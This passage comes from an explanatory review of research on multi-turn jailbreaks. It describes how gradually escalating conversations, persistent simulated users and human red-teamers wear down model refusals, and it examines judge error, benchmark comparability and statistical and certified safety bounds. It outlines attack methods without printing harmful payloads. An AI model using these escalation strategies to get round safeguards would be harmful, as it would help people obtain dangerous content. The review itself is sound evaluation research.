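Li and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests in three ways: as a single direct request, as up to ten attempts rephrased after each refusal, and as a conversation of up to ten turns that built up gradually from related harmless topics. GPT-4o judged the replies, and a request counted as a success if any reply in the conversation scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. The last column below, calculated from their first, shows the success rate ten independent tries would have if all requests were equally hard.

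| Model | One direct request | Up to ten retries | Gradual build-up | Ten independent tries (calculated ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Asking ten times added only 2 to 6 percentage points, whereas the gradual conversation added 39 to 62. Li and colleagues conclude that how intent is organised across the turns matters more than the length of the conversation or the number of queries.

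But according to the last column, ten independent tries could in principle do about as well as the gradual conversation for three of the four models. The retries fell far below that ceiling either because the requests differ greatly in difficulty, in which case fresh tries wouldn't help much either, or because the retries weren't independent. They all took place in one conversation, and the earlier refusals in its history should make the next refusal more likely. Li and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. Refusals also tend to be short, so the two kinds of conversation probably match better in number of turns than in amount of text.

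A second experiment avoids some of this by comparing conversations with the same number of turns, all of which lead up to the harmful request through other questions. These questions either become steadily more malicious, stay mild, or come in a shuffled order. The table shows the success rates for 50 harmful requests.

| Model | Steadily more malicious | Mild throughout | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
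| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |

Steadily escalating questions never did worse than mild or shuffled ones, and on Llama-3 they did far better than both. Results on the other models were less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On Gemma, the shuffled order came within 6 points, or three requests out of 50, so order may hardly matter there. On the two Vicuna models, mild questions worked just as well as escalating ones, but shuffling ruined the attack, possibly because a malicious question came early and drew a refusal that then stayed in the history. The attack worked on Mistral and Qwen2 almost regardless of how the questions were organised. "Organisation" seems to refer to somewhat different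 things in different models, and none of the seven is a current frontier model. In their formal finding, Li and colleagues appropriately claim only that the results are "consistent with a contribution from intent organization beyond accumulated context volume".

Their other experiments suggest that the number of attempts and how they are organised both matter. When they raised the number of separate approaches to the same request from one to five, the success rate rose and then levelled off. They attribute the rise mainly to a better chance of finding an approach that works, which is the same as the lottery argument. Removing the gradual reasoning within each approach lowered success more than reducing the number of approaches did. In a comparison that held the number of turns and retries constant, an attacker model that adapted its plan to the replies succeeded more often than one with a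 fixed plan against all four target models. The success rate rose from 54% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 27% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash, the newest model in the set. However, the adaptive attacker also had several plans to choose from, while the fixed one had only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting.

The missing control is to send each harmful request ten times, in separate conversations with no history, and compare the success rate with that of one gradual ten-turn conversation. If the separate attempts came close to the ceiling in the table, much of what looks like a weakness in conversation would be ordinary randomness, and single-turn tests could catch it by repeating each prompt. If they stayed near the retry figures, the case that the conversation's organisation matters would be far stronger. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results point towards the second outcome,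 because the history changed the model's representation of a reply whose words stayed the same, which repetition alone can't do. But they studied only five conversations, and they measured representations rather than how often the model complied.

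## Experiments with simulated conversations

Most of the evidence about safety failures in conversation comes from experiments in which a person or a program plays a user with a harmful aim. To test the bakery's assistant, an experimenter would list the secret recipes as targets and find someone to play the customer. She would limit the number of turns, choose a judge and set a rule for when to stop.

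A scripted user costs almost nothing and puts the same questions to every assistant. But the script can't adapt to the answers, so its fifth question may make no sense after the assistant's fourth reply. A person or model that adapts to the replies is closer to a real user, but then no two assistants face quite the same conversation.

The stopping rule changes what the experimenter can count. Suppose the assistant reveals the recipe in its fourth reply and discusses it in the next six. If the experimenter stops at the first leak, she records one failed conversation. If she continues to the tenth reply, she records seven bad replies out of ten and can see whether the assistant goes back to refusing.

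### Long conversations with a persistent user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) let every conversation run to its limit. They tested the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI), Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) and Gemma-4-26B (Google). Each conversation opened with one of two requests, either for specialised medical advice such as drug doses or for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

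The experiments measure conversation length by depth, which numbers the messages from 0. Depth 0 is the opening request, odd depths are the model's replies, and later even depths are the simulated user's follow-ups. A conversation to depth 11 therefore has 6 full turns, and one to depth 101 has 51, although the paper describes them as having 11 and 101 turns.

In the shorter experiment, the model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, and this branching continued to depth 11. The deepest level had $2^{11}$, or 2,048, replies. Salmani and Lewis built ten of these trees for each model and request. The search, which they call exhaustive, follows every branch it creates, but two samples at each step are a tiny fraction of what either side might have written. A tree of depth 101 would be too large to generate, so the longer experiment used 2,500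 unbranched conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 (6th reply) | Depth 101 (51st reply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
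| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

All three models responded safely to the weapons request more often than to the medical one, but by the 51st reply more than half of their answers to the weapons request were unsafe. The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first six replies and by only 16 to 23 more over the next 45, so even a six-turn test would have detected most of the decline. Repeated attempts alone can't explain the decline, because each figure is the share of safe replies at a single point in the conversation, and independent attempts at the same request would leave that share unchanged.

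The starting figures are less reliable than they look because each tree has only two first replies. Ten trees give 20 replies for each model and request, so Gemma's 85% means 17 out of 20. The figures for depth 11 are based on far more replies, but replies on the same tree share much of their history, so they provide less evidence than the same number of replies from separate conversations.

Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages. Early on, it labelled many of these unsafe and most of the model's replies safe. The user's messages then generally became milder, and for much of the conversation after depth 30 to 40, the classifier labelled about half or more of them safe. The model's replies still kept getting worse. If a model reacted only to the latest message, milder messages should have brought safer replies, so the earlier conversation also seems to influence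 the replies.

Salmani and Lewis are rightly cautious about this finding. A message that Llama Guard labels safe can still pursue the harmful aim indirectly, as "And how much of that?" does in the bakery example. The model's compliance could even cause the milder messages, since a user who already has an answer can politely ask for more detail. The number of turns, the repetition and the model's earlier concessions also increase together, and Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone causes the decline. A useful control would be to hold an equally long but harmless conversation with the model and then make the original request.

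Llama Guard, the judge, may also have contributed to the decline by flagging harmless replies more often towards the end of conversations. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that increasingly hostile context can influence a classifier that reads the full conversation. They made an initial comparison of scoring with and without that context, but left checks by other judges and by people to later work. An "unsafe" label also does not establish that a reply was catastrophic.

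Using the same weights in both roles prevents either side from outclassing the other, but it also means that each model faced a different user. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that two requests can't show how common the decline is. The models are small by current standards and ran locally, without the classifiers and account monitoring used with commercial chatbots. The experiment is good evidence that refusals can wear down under persistent pressure, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to the chatbots most people use.

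### Which harms rise with added turns

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 10,389 scripted conversations, each with two to six user messages, that pursue 2,665 distinct harmful objectives in 26 categories. A test with this many targets can show whether the effect of conversation depends on the subject. On a single try, the scripts succeeded 68% to 83% of the time against five models, with Llama Guard as judge.

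The researchers compared the multi-turn scripts with single-turn prompts that an existing attack program wrote for the same objectives. The multi-turn scripts succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of turns grew. In the five categories with the lowest single-turn success rates, six-turn conversations raised the rate by as much as 44.8 percentage points. A category that looks safe in a single-turn test may therefore be much less safe in conversation, although the categories with the lowest rates also had the most room to rise.

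This comparison favours the multi-turn scripts because Song and colleagues kept a script only if it had succeeded against several models while they were building the collection, whereas the single-turn prompts went through no such selection.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix partly avoids this problem. Song and colleagues took 50 new requests, chosen for being unlike those in the collection, and had their trained script-writing models turn them into conversations. Conversations of two to six turns raised the success rate from 8% to 20.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 8% to 14.8% on Qwen3-8B, and from 14% to 16.8% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Conversations of seven to ten turns did slightly better on Qwen and DeepSeek but worse on Llama, at 14.8%. These gains are much smaller, and with only 50 requests some of the differences may be noise. But they are probably a better estimate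 of how much conversation adds when nobody has selected the request in advance.

Attacks succeeded most often overall in the categories of high-risk medical or financial advice, computer intrusion, phishing and child abuse, with rates of at least 79%. Only some of these categories concern mass harm. Regulated advice, which should come from a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, makes up about a quarter of MultiBreak, while weapons and hazardous substances make up 7.5%. The average success rate across the whole collection is therefore a weak measure of how likely models are to give catastrophic responses.

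### What human testers achieved in 2024

Before models could play the attacker convincingly, the best evidence came from human testers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, to attack four defences that had looked strong in single-turn tests. Each tester had 30 minutes per target, and up to three testers could try the same target. Human reviewers, then GPT-4o, checked the claimed successes.

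Human testers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench targets against a defence called Cygnet, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Against the other three defences, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. More than 90% of the successful attacks on HarmBench targets took more than one turn. Li, Han and colleagues released 537 of the conversations as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ).

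These results can't be attributed to conversation alone. Unlike the automated attacks, the testers could use several turns, but they were also skilled people who adapted to each reply. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, and the 0% for Cygnet comes from its developers' own tests. The experiment did show that a near-zero success rate for automated single-turn attacks gives little assurance about what a determined person can do in half an hour.

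The testers found it harder to get answers to 43 biosecurity questions from a model whose developers had tried to remove the relevant knowledge. None of them had technical experience in biosecurity, and the 30-minute limit proved too short, so the researchers dropped it and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The success rate was still lower than against any of the HarmBench defences. Li, Han and colleagues suspect that extracting highly technical knowledge may require expertise in the field. If so, the result would be more reassuring about novices than about trained scientists.

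Newer models do better on MHJ, though the size of the improvement depends on which model judges the responses. When Song and colleagues replayed its multi-turn conversations against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack success rate was 40.2% with Llama Guard as the judge and 70.1% with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, the rates were 8.7% and 42.2%, respectively.

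Even the lower figure for GPT-5 may make it look safer than it is. The 2024 testers wrote their messages in response to other models, and the replayed messages don't adapt to GPT-5's answers. Li, Han and colleagues also removed many of the conversations about biological, chemical and cyber threats before releasing the dataset, partly to comply with export controls. A good score on the public version of MHJ is therefore weak evidence of safety against the harms that matter most here.

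### How a judge's errors inflate a low rate

Results can differ between judges even more than they did for GPT-5 on MHJ. On CoSafe, an older set of 1,400 three-turn dialogues, Song and colleagues report a success rate against GPT-5 of 0.6% with Llama Guard as judge and 51.9% with GPT-4o-mini. The choice of judge can therefore greatly change how safe the model appears.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful replies. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is

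$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and an experimenter gives it 10,000 replies.

| True rate | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 5.85% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 13.5% |
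| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 47.5% |

The same judge overstates the lowest rate almost sixfold and slightly understates the highest. It also makes large improvements look small. If a developer cut the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall only from 5.85% to about 5.1%.

An experimenter can calculate the true rate of catastrophic responses from the measured rate, but only if she knows the judge's error rates precisely. If the measured rate is 5.85%, a false-positive rate of 5% implies a true rate of 1%, while a false-positive rate of 4% implies about 2.2%. Checking a few dozen replies by hand isn't enough to tell these two false-positive rates apart.

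A judge's error rate also varies with the model under test. When people checked a sample of MultiBreak replies, Llama Guard had wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies from the DeepSeek model, 17.8% of those from Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, 2.4% of those from Llama-3.1-8B and none from GPT-4.1-mini. Using the same judge for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two models with the same true rate of 50% can score 60% and 46% with a judge that is 80% accurate on both, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each.

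A judge with a high false-positive rate can still be the better choice. The GPT judge flagged none of the DeepSeek model's harmless replies, but it agreed with the human reviewers on only 13.4% of the sample. The other 86.6% must therefore have been replies that the reviewers considered harmful and the judge missed. Llama Guard was much more accurate on that sample because there were few harmless replies for it to flag wrongly.

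### Why published rates can't be compared

Even a perfect judge would not make most published rates comparable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a distinction from Chouldechova and colleagues between measuring something inaccurately and comparing rates that measure different things. The three experiments above measure different things, as their designs show.

| | Salmani and Lewis | Song and colleagues | Li, Han and colleagues |
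|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 2 requests | 2,665 objectives | 240 HarmBench targets |
| Who plays the user | A copy of the tested model | A fixed script | Experienced testers |
| Limit | 6 or 51 turns | 2 to 6 turns | 30 minutes per person |
| Tries | Every reply counts separately | 1, 5 or 10 per script | Up to 3 people per target |
| Judge | Llama Guard 4 | Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, separately | Human reviewers, then GPT-4o |
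| End of a conversation | At the depth limit | At the end of the script | On success or when time runs out |
| What the percentage counts | Safe replies at one depth | Scripts that succeed | Targets reached |

A rate of 70% would mean that 70% of replies at one depth were unsafe in the first experiment, 70% of scripts worked in the second, and testers reached 70% of the targets in the third. These rates cannot be converted into one another without the underlying data.

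The choice of test requests can raise a jailbreak's measured success rate, whatever the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the political category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. Yet Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in that category as a sign of weak safeguards, even though it is appropriate for a model to answer most such requests.

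Retries have an even larger effect. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own jailbreak and 31% for a rival, but they selected the most harmful-looking of 392 replies for their own method and took a single reply for the rival. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, 83% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. The best of the 17 methods that Chu and colleagues had tested on that model scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

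MultiBreak avoids this confusion by reporting success rates for one, five and ten tries. With Llama Guard as judge, its success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rises from 68.2% to 91.3% and then 93.8%.

### What an experiment should report

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to compare published multi-turn success rates and instead propose the minimum information needed to interpret one. A report should define which behaviour counts as harmful and describe what the attacker can see and change. It should state the number of attempts and the stopping rule, and explain how the judge treats partial answers and refusals. It should also give the exact model version, hidden instructions, settings and permitted tools, because a hosted chatbot can change while its name stays the same. Finally, it should state how often the model refuses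 harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

For multi-turn tests, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting the maximum number of turns and whether the attacker can see any hidden signals from the safeguards. Reports should also state whether each trial starts with an empty history, and whether one harmful reply counts as success or the attacker has to complete a whole harmful task. Experimenters should set several attempt limits in advance and publish the results for each, with confidence intervals, so that they can't pick the most striking one afterwards. Ulurmak and Kurban also recommend reporting how much the attempts differed, since a hundred near-copies of one prompt are a much weaker test than a hundred distinct prompts.

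The three experiments only partly meet these rules. MultiBreak comes closest on attempts and judges, but its success rates don't show how often a model refuses harmless questions. Salmani and Lewis state their turn limit and let every conversation run to it, but they give only the share of safe replies at each depth. They recommend that future tests also report the time to the first unsafe reply and whether the model recovers afterwards, which would show how many conversations ever included an unsafe reply.

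Full disclosure is also harder to justify for catastrophic targets than for most others. Salmani and Lewis withhold their two requests and all the unsafe replies, and Li, Han and colleagues removed every model reply from the public dataset. Both decisions are sensible, but they mean outsiders cannot check the targets or the judge's verdicts for the most dangerous cases. Independent reviewers could check the results if they were given confidential access to the withheld material.

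## Statistical bounds on the probability of a catastrophic response

A benchmark's success rate measures performance only on the conversations it includes, and even a large benchmark includes almost none of the conversations people could have. For example, a benchmark of 20 scripted conversations with five different questions each, and no question shared between them, has 100 questions. People could recombine these into $100^5$, or ten billion, five-question conversations (about nine billion if no question repeats). The original 20 are one in 500 million of these, so a model could get a perfect score on the benchmark and still fail a third of the other conversations.

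C3LLM, a framework that Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, estimates how often a randomly drawn conversation contains a catastrophic response. Testing every possible conversation is impossible, so the framework uses a random sample and states a margin of error, as pollsters do with voters. Wang and colleagues assume that every model will fail in some conversation, so finding one such failure does little to show how models compare.

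### Drawing conversations at random

For each of their 68 main harmful targets, Wang and colleagues needed a population of questions to sample from. They had three language models write questions that were related to the target but less harmful, and kept 100 of them. They then arranged these questions in a graph, a network in which each question is a point (node) and a line (edge) joins two questions if their meanings are similar but not nearly identical.

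To measure similarity, a small language model turns each question into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The similarity score of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. An edge joins two questions if their score is between 0.4 and 0.8. On the bakery's graph, "Which flour do you use?" might have an edge to "How hot are your ovens?" but not to "When do you close?"

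A Markov process then walks through the graph. This is a random process in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current state. Here the state includes the current question and the set of questions already used, so that no question comes up twice. The walk gives every possible conversation a definite probability. Suppose the bakery's graph has ten questions and the walk builds a three-question conversation from the end backwards. It picks the last question with probability 1/10, one of that question's two neighbours with probability 1/2, and one of three unused neighbours of that question with probability 1/3. That conversation has a probability of 1/60. (The full definition also rescales the probabilities to allow for walks that run out of unused neighbours.)

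Wang and colleagues use four distributions, each a different way of sampling the same 100 questions:

- The random-node distribution ignores the edges, picks five questions independently, and adds a jailbreak text to each with 20% probability.
- The plain graph path moves along edges, so each question is related to the one before it.
- The constrained graph path does the same but always ends on a question close to the harmful target.
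- The adaptive distribution also follows edges, and weights the next step by whether the model has just answered or refused.

In a plain-language article, Wang and colleagues rank these ways of choosing questions by the attacker's ability, from independent questions at the bottom to adaptive steering at the top. The main experiments don't fit that ranking well because of the jailbreak texts. With a 20% chance of a jailbreak text at each of five questions, about 67% of the random-node conversations ($1 - 0.8^5$) contain at least one.

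### From 50 conversations to an interval

For each target and distribution, Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations with the model under test. A conversation counts as a failure if the judge flags any of its five replies. The remaining step is to infer from the number of failures how often the model would fail across all the conversations the distribution could produce.

They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934. If $k$ of $n$ conversations fail, the lower end $p_L$ and upper end $p_U$ of a 95% confidence interval are the solutions of

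$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p_L^{\,i} (1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_U^{\,i} (1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

The sum on the left is the chance of seeing $k$ or more failures if the true failure probability were $p_L$. The method rules out any probability below $p_L$ because the chance of seeing $k$ or more failures would then be less than 2.5%. The sum on the right is used in the same way to rule out probabilities that are too high. An interval calculated this way contains the true probability at least 95% of the time, and its lower end is the certified lower bound.

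When no conversation fails, the lower bound is 0 and the second equation shrinks to $(1-p_U)^n = 0.025$. For 50 conversations this gives

$$p_U = 1 - 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.071$$

So after 50 conversations without a single failure, the model could still fail in 7.1% of them.

| Failures in 50 conversations | 95% interval for the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 | 0.05% to 10.6% |
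| 10 | 10.0% to 33.7% |
| 25 | 35.5% to 64.5% |
| 35 | 55.4% to 82.1% |

A tester can show that a model is dangerous with fifty conversations, but needs far more to show that it is safe. Lowering the upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic response to 1% would take about 370 conversations without a failure. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,700 such conversations, and a bound of one in a million about 3.7 million. Testing all 68 targets to the 0.1% level would require more than 250,000 conversations for each distribution and model, and a single failure on any target would push its bound above 0.1%.

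Larger samples also narrow the interval when failures are common, but slowly. If half the conversations fail, the interval runs from about 36% to 64% with 50 conversations and from about 43% to 57% with 200. Wang and colleagues chose 50 as a compromise between cost and precision. When they repeated one test ten times, the bounds varied little.

The formula requires conversations to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Replies within a conversation can depend on each other to any degree, because the whole conversation counts as one trial. This is a strength of the approach, since nobody has a good model of that dependence.

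### Results for six models

The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced most of them, so the figures below are weak evidence about today's chatbots. For each model, the table gives the results from the distributions with the lowest and highest bounds. Each interval runs from the median lower end to the median upper end across the 28 chemistry and biology targets or the 40 cybercrime targets.

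| Model | Chemistry and biology, lowest | Chemistry and biology, highest | Cybercrime, lowest | Cybercrime, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.1–10.6% | 1.3–16.5% | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 10.1–33.7% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.6–35.9% | 21.2–48.8% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% |
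| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 55.4–82.1% | 47.2–75.3% | 72.1–93.5% |
| Mistral-Large | 31.8–60.7% | 55.4–82.1% | 40.3–69.1% | 65.2–89.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 has the worst result, with a median lower bound of 72.1% in cybercrime. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier both have near-zero lower bounds in chemistry and biology. However, a model's safety in one subject is a poor guide to its safety in another. Claude's lower bound in cybercrime is 19.5% under two of the distributions, but it never exceeds 0.5% in the secondary category of illegal acts.

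The models differed sharply in their responses to the jailbreak texts. For DeepSeek and Mistral, the random-node distribution produced the highest bounds in both categories, although its questions are unconnected. For Claude and gpt-oss in cybercrime, it produced the lowest bounds, and connected conversations were more effective. Ending on a question close to the target raised the median interval in nine of the twelve comparisons with the plain path, left two unchanged and lowered one, for gpt-oss in chemistry and biology. Wang and colleagues nonetheless report that it "consistently increases" the risk.

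Nova's good result calls for some caution. Three of the paper's six authors work at Amazon, which makes Nova, and a gift from Amazon Research supported the work. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the method leaves less room for favouritism than a hand-picked list would. Wang and colleagues also attribute Nova's low risk largely to built-in guardrails that block potentially unsafe content, so the test measured the model together with its filters.

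### What the bound certifies

A certified lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic response, such as 72%, depends on the model, the distribution of conversations and the judge. Reporting the bound without all three can mislead readers.

The distribution of questions matters most. Most real users never ask anything like these questions, so the 72% figure doesn't measure how often DeepSeek-R1 gave dangerous answers to the public. The upper end of an interval also doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve, since a determined attacker wouldn't pick questions at random from somebody else's list of 100. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large, the two models with the highest risk, were also two of the three models that wrote the questions. This may be a coincidence, but a test with questions from other sources would show whether the ranking depends on who wrote them.

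The adaptive distribution also makes models harder to compare. Its next question depends on whether the model has refused, so a model that refuses often gets different conversations from one that answers everything. Each model's interval is valid, but the intervals for two models describe different populations of conversations.

An interval of 40% to 60% bounds the chance that one random run of a randomly drawn conversation produces a catastrophic response. Wang and colleagues suggest it means that at least 40% of the possible sequences can trigger such a response. That would follow only if all sequences were equally likely and each one always had the same outcome, but replies vary at random.

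The interval also depends on the judge's verdicts being correct, and the chance of a false alarm grows with each reply in a conversation. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The chance of at least one false alarm in five replies is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, so the tester would typically record 11 failures in 50 conversations. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the failure rate would then be above 11%, although the true rate is zero. Running more conversations would not fix this, because the interval would narrow around 23%.

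Results vary a lot between targets, which the medians in the table don't show. Wang and colleagues counted how often the certified lower bound exceeded the rate from a single-turn test by more than 5 percentage points. For Nova in chemistry and biology, it did so in 52 of the 112 combinations of target and distribution. In each of those, the lower bound must have been above 5%, although the highest median lower bound is only 1.3%. Nova was evidently much less safe on some targets than its median suggests, and the worst targets matter more than the typical one when the harm is catastrophic.

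A median of interval endpoints is not a 95% confidence interval for any quantity. The main experiments produced 1,632 separate intervals across the six models. At 95% confidence, up to about 80 of them can be expected to miss the true value, and there is no way to tell which.

A more basic problem with the single-turn comparison is that a five-turn conversation has five chances to fail, while a single question has one. If turns were independent, a failure rate of only 22.5% per turn would produce DeepSeek's 72% over five turns. This problem affects Wang and colleagues' conclusion that single-turn tests substantially underestimate the risk. They base it on the certified lower bound, which exceeded the single-turn rate by more than 5 percentage points in 1,078 of the 1,632 cases (66%) across all models and both categories.

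The comparison with fixed five-turn conversations is fairer. These conversations used the same 100 questions, in the 20 groups of five in which the models wrote them. Here the certified lower bound was more than 5 points higher in only 173 cases, or 11%. Most of the apparent advantage over single-turn testing therefore disappears when both methods use the same number of turns.

The 11% is still informative because the comparison is strict. With 50 conversations and a failure rate near one half, the lower bound is about 14 points below the observed rate, so the observed rate had to exceed the fixed list's result by almost 20 points to count. The fixed list also had only 20 conversations for each target. Fixed lists may well miss some risks, but the single-turn comparison makes the problem look far bigger than this experiment supports.

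Because so much depends on the distribution, it helps if other people can read and change it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) presents a programming language for this purpose. A Lumos program describes a graph, how to sample from it, and the behaviour to check for. The system then draws independent samples and calculates the interval. Chaudhary and Gagandeep Singh, who also worked on C3LLM, rewrote its graph-path test in Lumos with their colleagues.

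Chaudhary and colleagues argue that when researchers write such tests as one-off scripts, the safety claim gets mixed with technical details and policymakers can't check it. They say they use statistics because methods that prove things about a neural network from its internal parameters don't scale to models this large, and outsiders can't see the parameters of commercial models. In one example unrelated to mass harm, they certify that a small Qwen model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. A clear program makes it easier to debate whether a distribution is realistic, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

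### Guarantees that shrink with every turn

Wang and colleagues certify an average over random conversations, but a company that wants to promise safety needs a guarantee against the worst conversation an attacker could choose. Liu, Chong and colleagues try to provide such a guarantee in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (August 2026).

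The obvious approach is to certify one turn and multiply. Let $p$ be the lowest probability that a conversation that has been safe so far stays safe for another turn, whichever permitted message the attacker picks. Then the probability that it stays safe for $k$ turns is at least

$$p^k$$

With a per-turn bound of $p = 0.95$, the guaranteed probability that the whole conversation is safe is 60% after ten turns, 36% after 20 and only 8% after 50. To guarantee at least 90%, a developer could allow no more than two turns. These are lower bounds, so the certificate can't rule out failure in 92% of 50-turn conversations, but the true rate may be lower.

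Liu and colleagues prove that no method can give a better guarantee than $p^k$ without a further assumption about how conversations behave. Their proof uses a system with no memory, in which each turn is independent of the others and has the same chance of staying safe. For such a system, $p^k$ is exact, so a better guarantee requires showing that real conversations have more structure.

One kind of order they propose is that conversations tend to stay in one area, or "mode", for a while. They calculate a separate safety level for turns within a mode and for moves between modes. In one of their examples, a conversation of 20 turns stays within a mode on 17 of them, each at least 98% safe, and changes mode on three, each at least 70% safe. The guarantee is then

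$$0.98^{17} \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.24$$

If every turn counted as 70% safe, the guarantee would be less than 0.1% instead of 24%. But the 24% guarantee holds only if the attacker changes mode no more than three times, and an attacker who learned that these changes were risky for the model would presumably make more of them. Liu and colleagues found their modes by grouping 500 harmless conversations, and they acknowledge that these may not cover the areas an attacker would explore.

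Their other proposal, safety persistence, is less convincing. They define $\beta$ as the probability that a conversation stays safe for a turn and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe territory, whatever the attacker does. The guarantee then becomes $\beta^k$, which is better than $p^k$ only if $\beta$ is greater than $p$. But under their definitions $\beta$ can't be greater than $p$, because staying safe and keeping a distance is a stricter condition than staying safe. They estimated both values from samples and got 0.79 for $\beta$ and 0.78 for $p$ on LLaMA-2, a difference so small that it could easily be sampling error.

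They calculated the combined guarantee for six older models and compared it with the share of conversations that stayed safe under a gradual multi-turn attack.

| Model | Certified, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Certified, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
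| LLaMA-2-7B | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

The observed figures were always higher than the certified ones, which Liu and colleagues take as confirmation that the guarantee holds in practice. This confirmation is weak because the formal guarantee covers only attackers who change a few characters in a reference message. In the bakery example, it covers a customer who misspells "recipe" but not one who asks about the flour instead. Gradual attacks change the meaning of what the user asks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate doesn't cover this. Another attack might push the observed figures below the certified ones without contradicting the mathematics.

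The observed figures are also less precise than the paper reports. Liu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each setting and reported 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals of at most 5 percentage points either way. For 62 safe conversations in 100, the formula gives an interval of about 52% to 72%, or about 10 points either way. The harmful prompts concern violence, illegal activities and hate speech in general, and the default judge checks for refusals and unsafe keywords, so the percentages don't measure how often catastrophic responses occur.

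Certifying a worst case is still valuable, and the framework could cover changes of meaning if someone found a way to certify a single turn against them. For now, a guarantee of 32% safety over ten turns against spelling changes would be too weak to rely on when the risk involves a weapon.

### Failures too rare to sample

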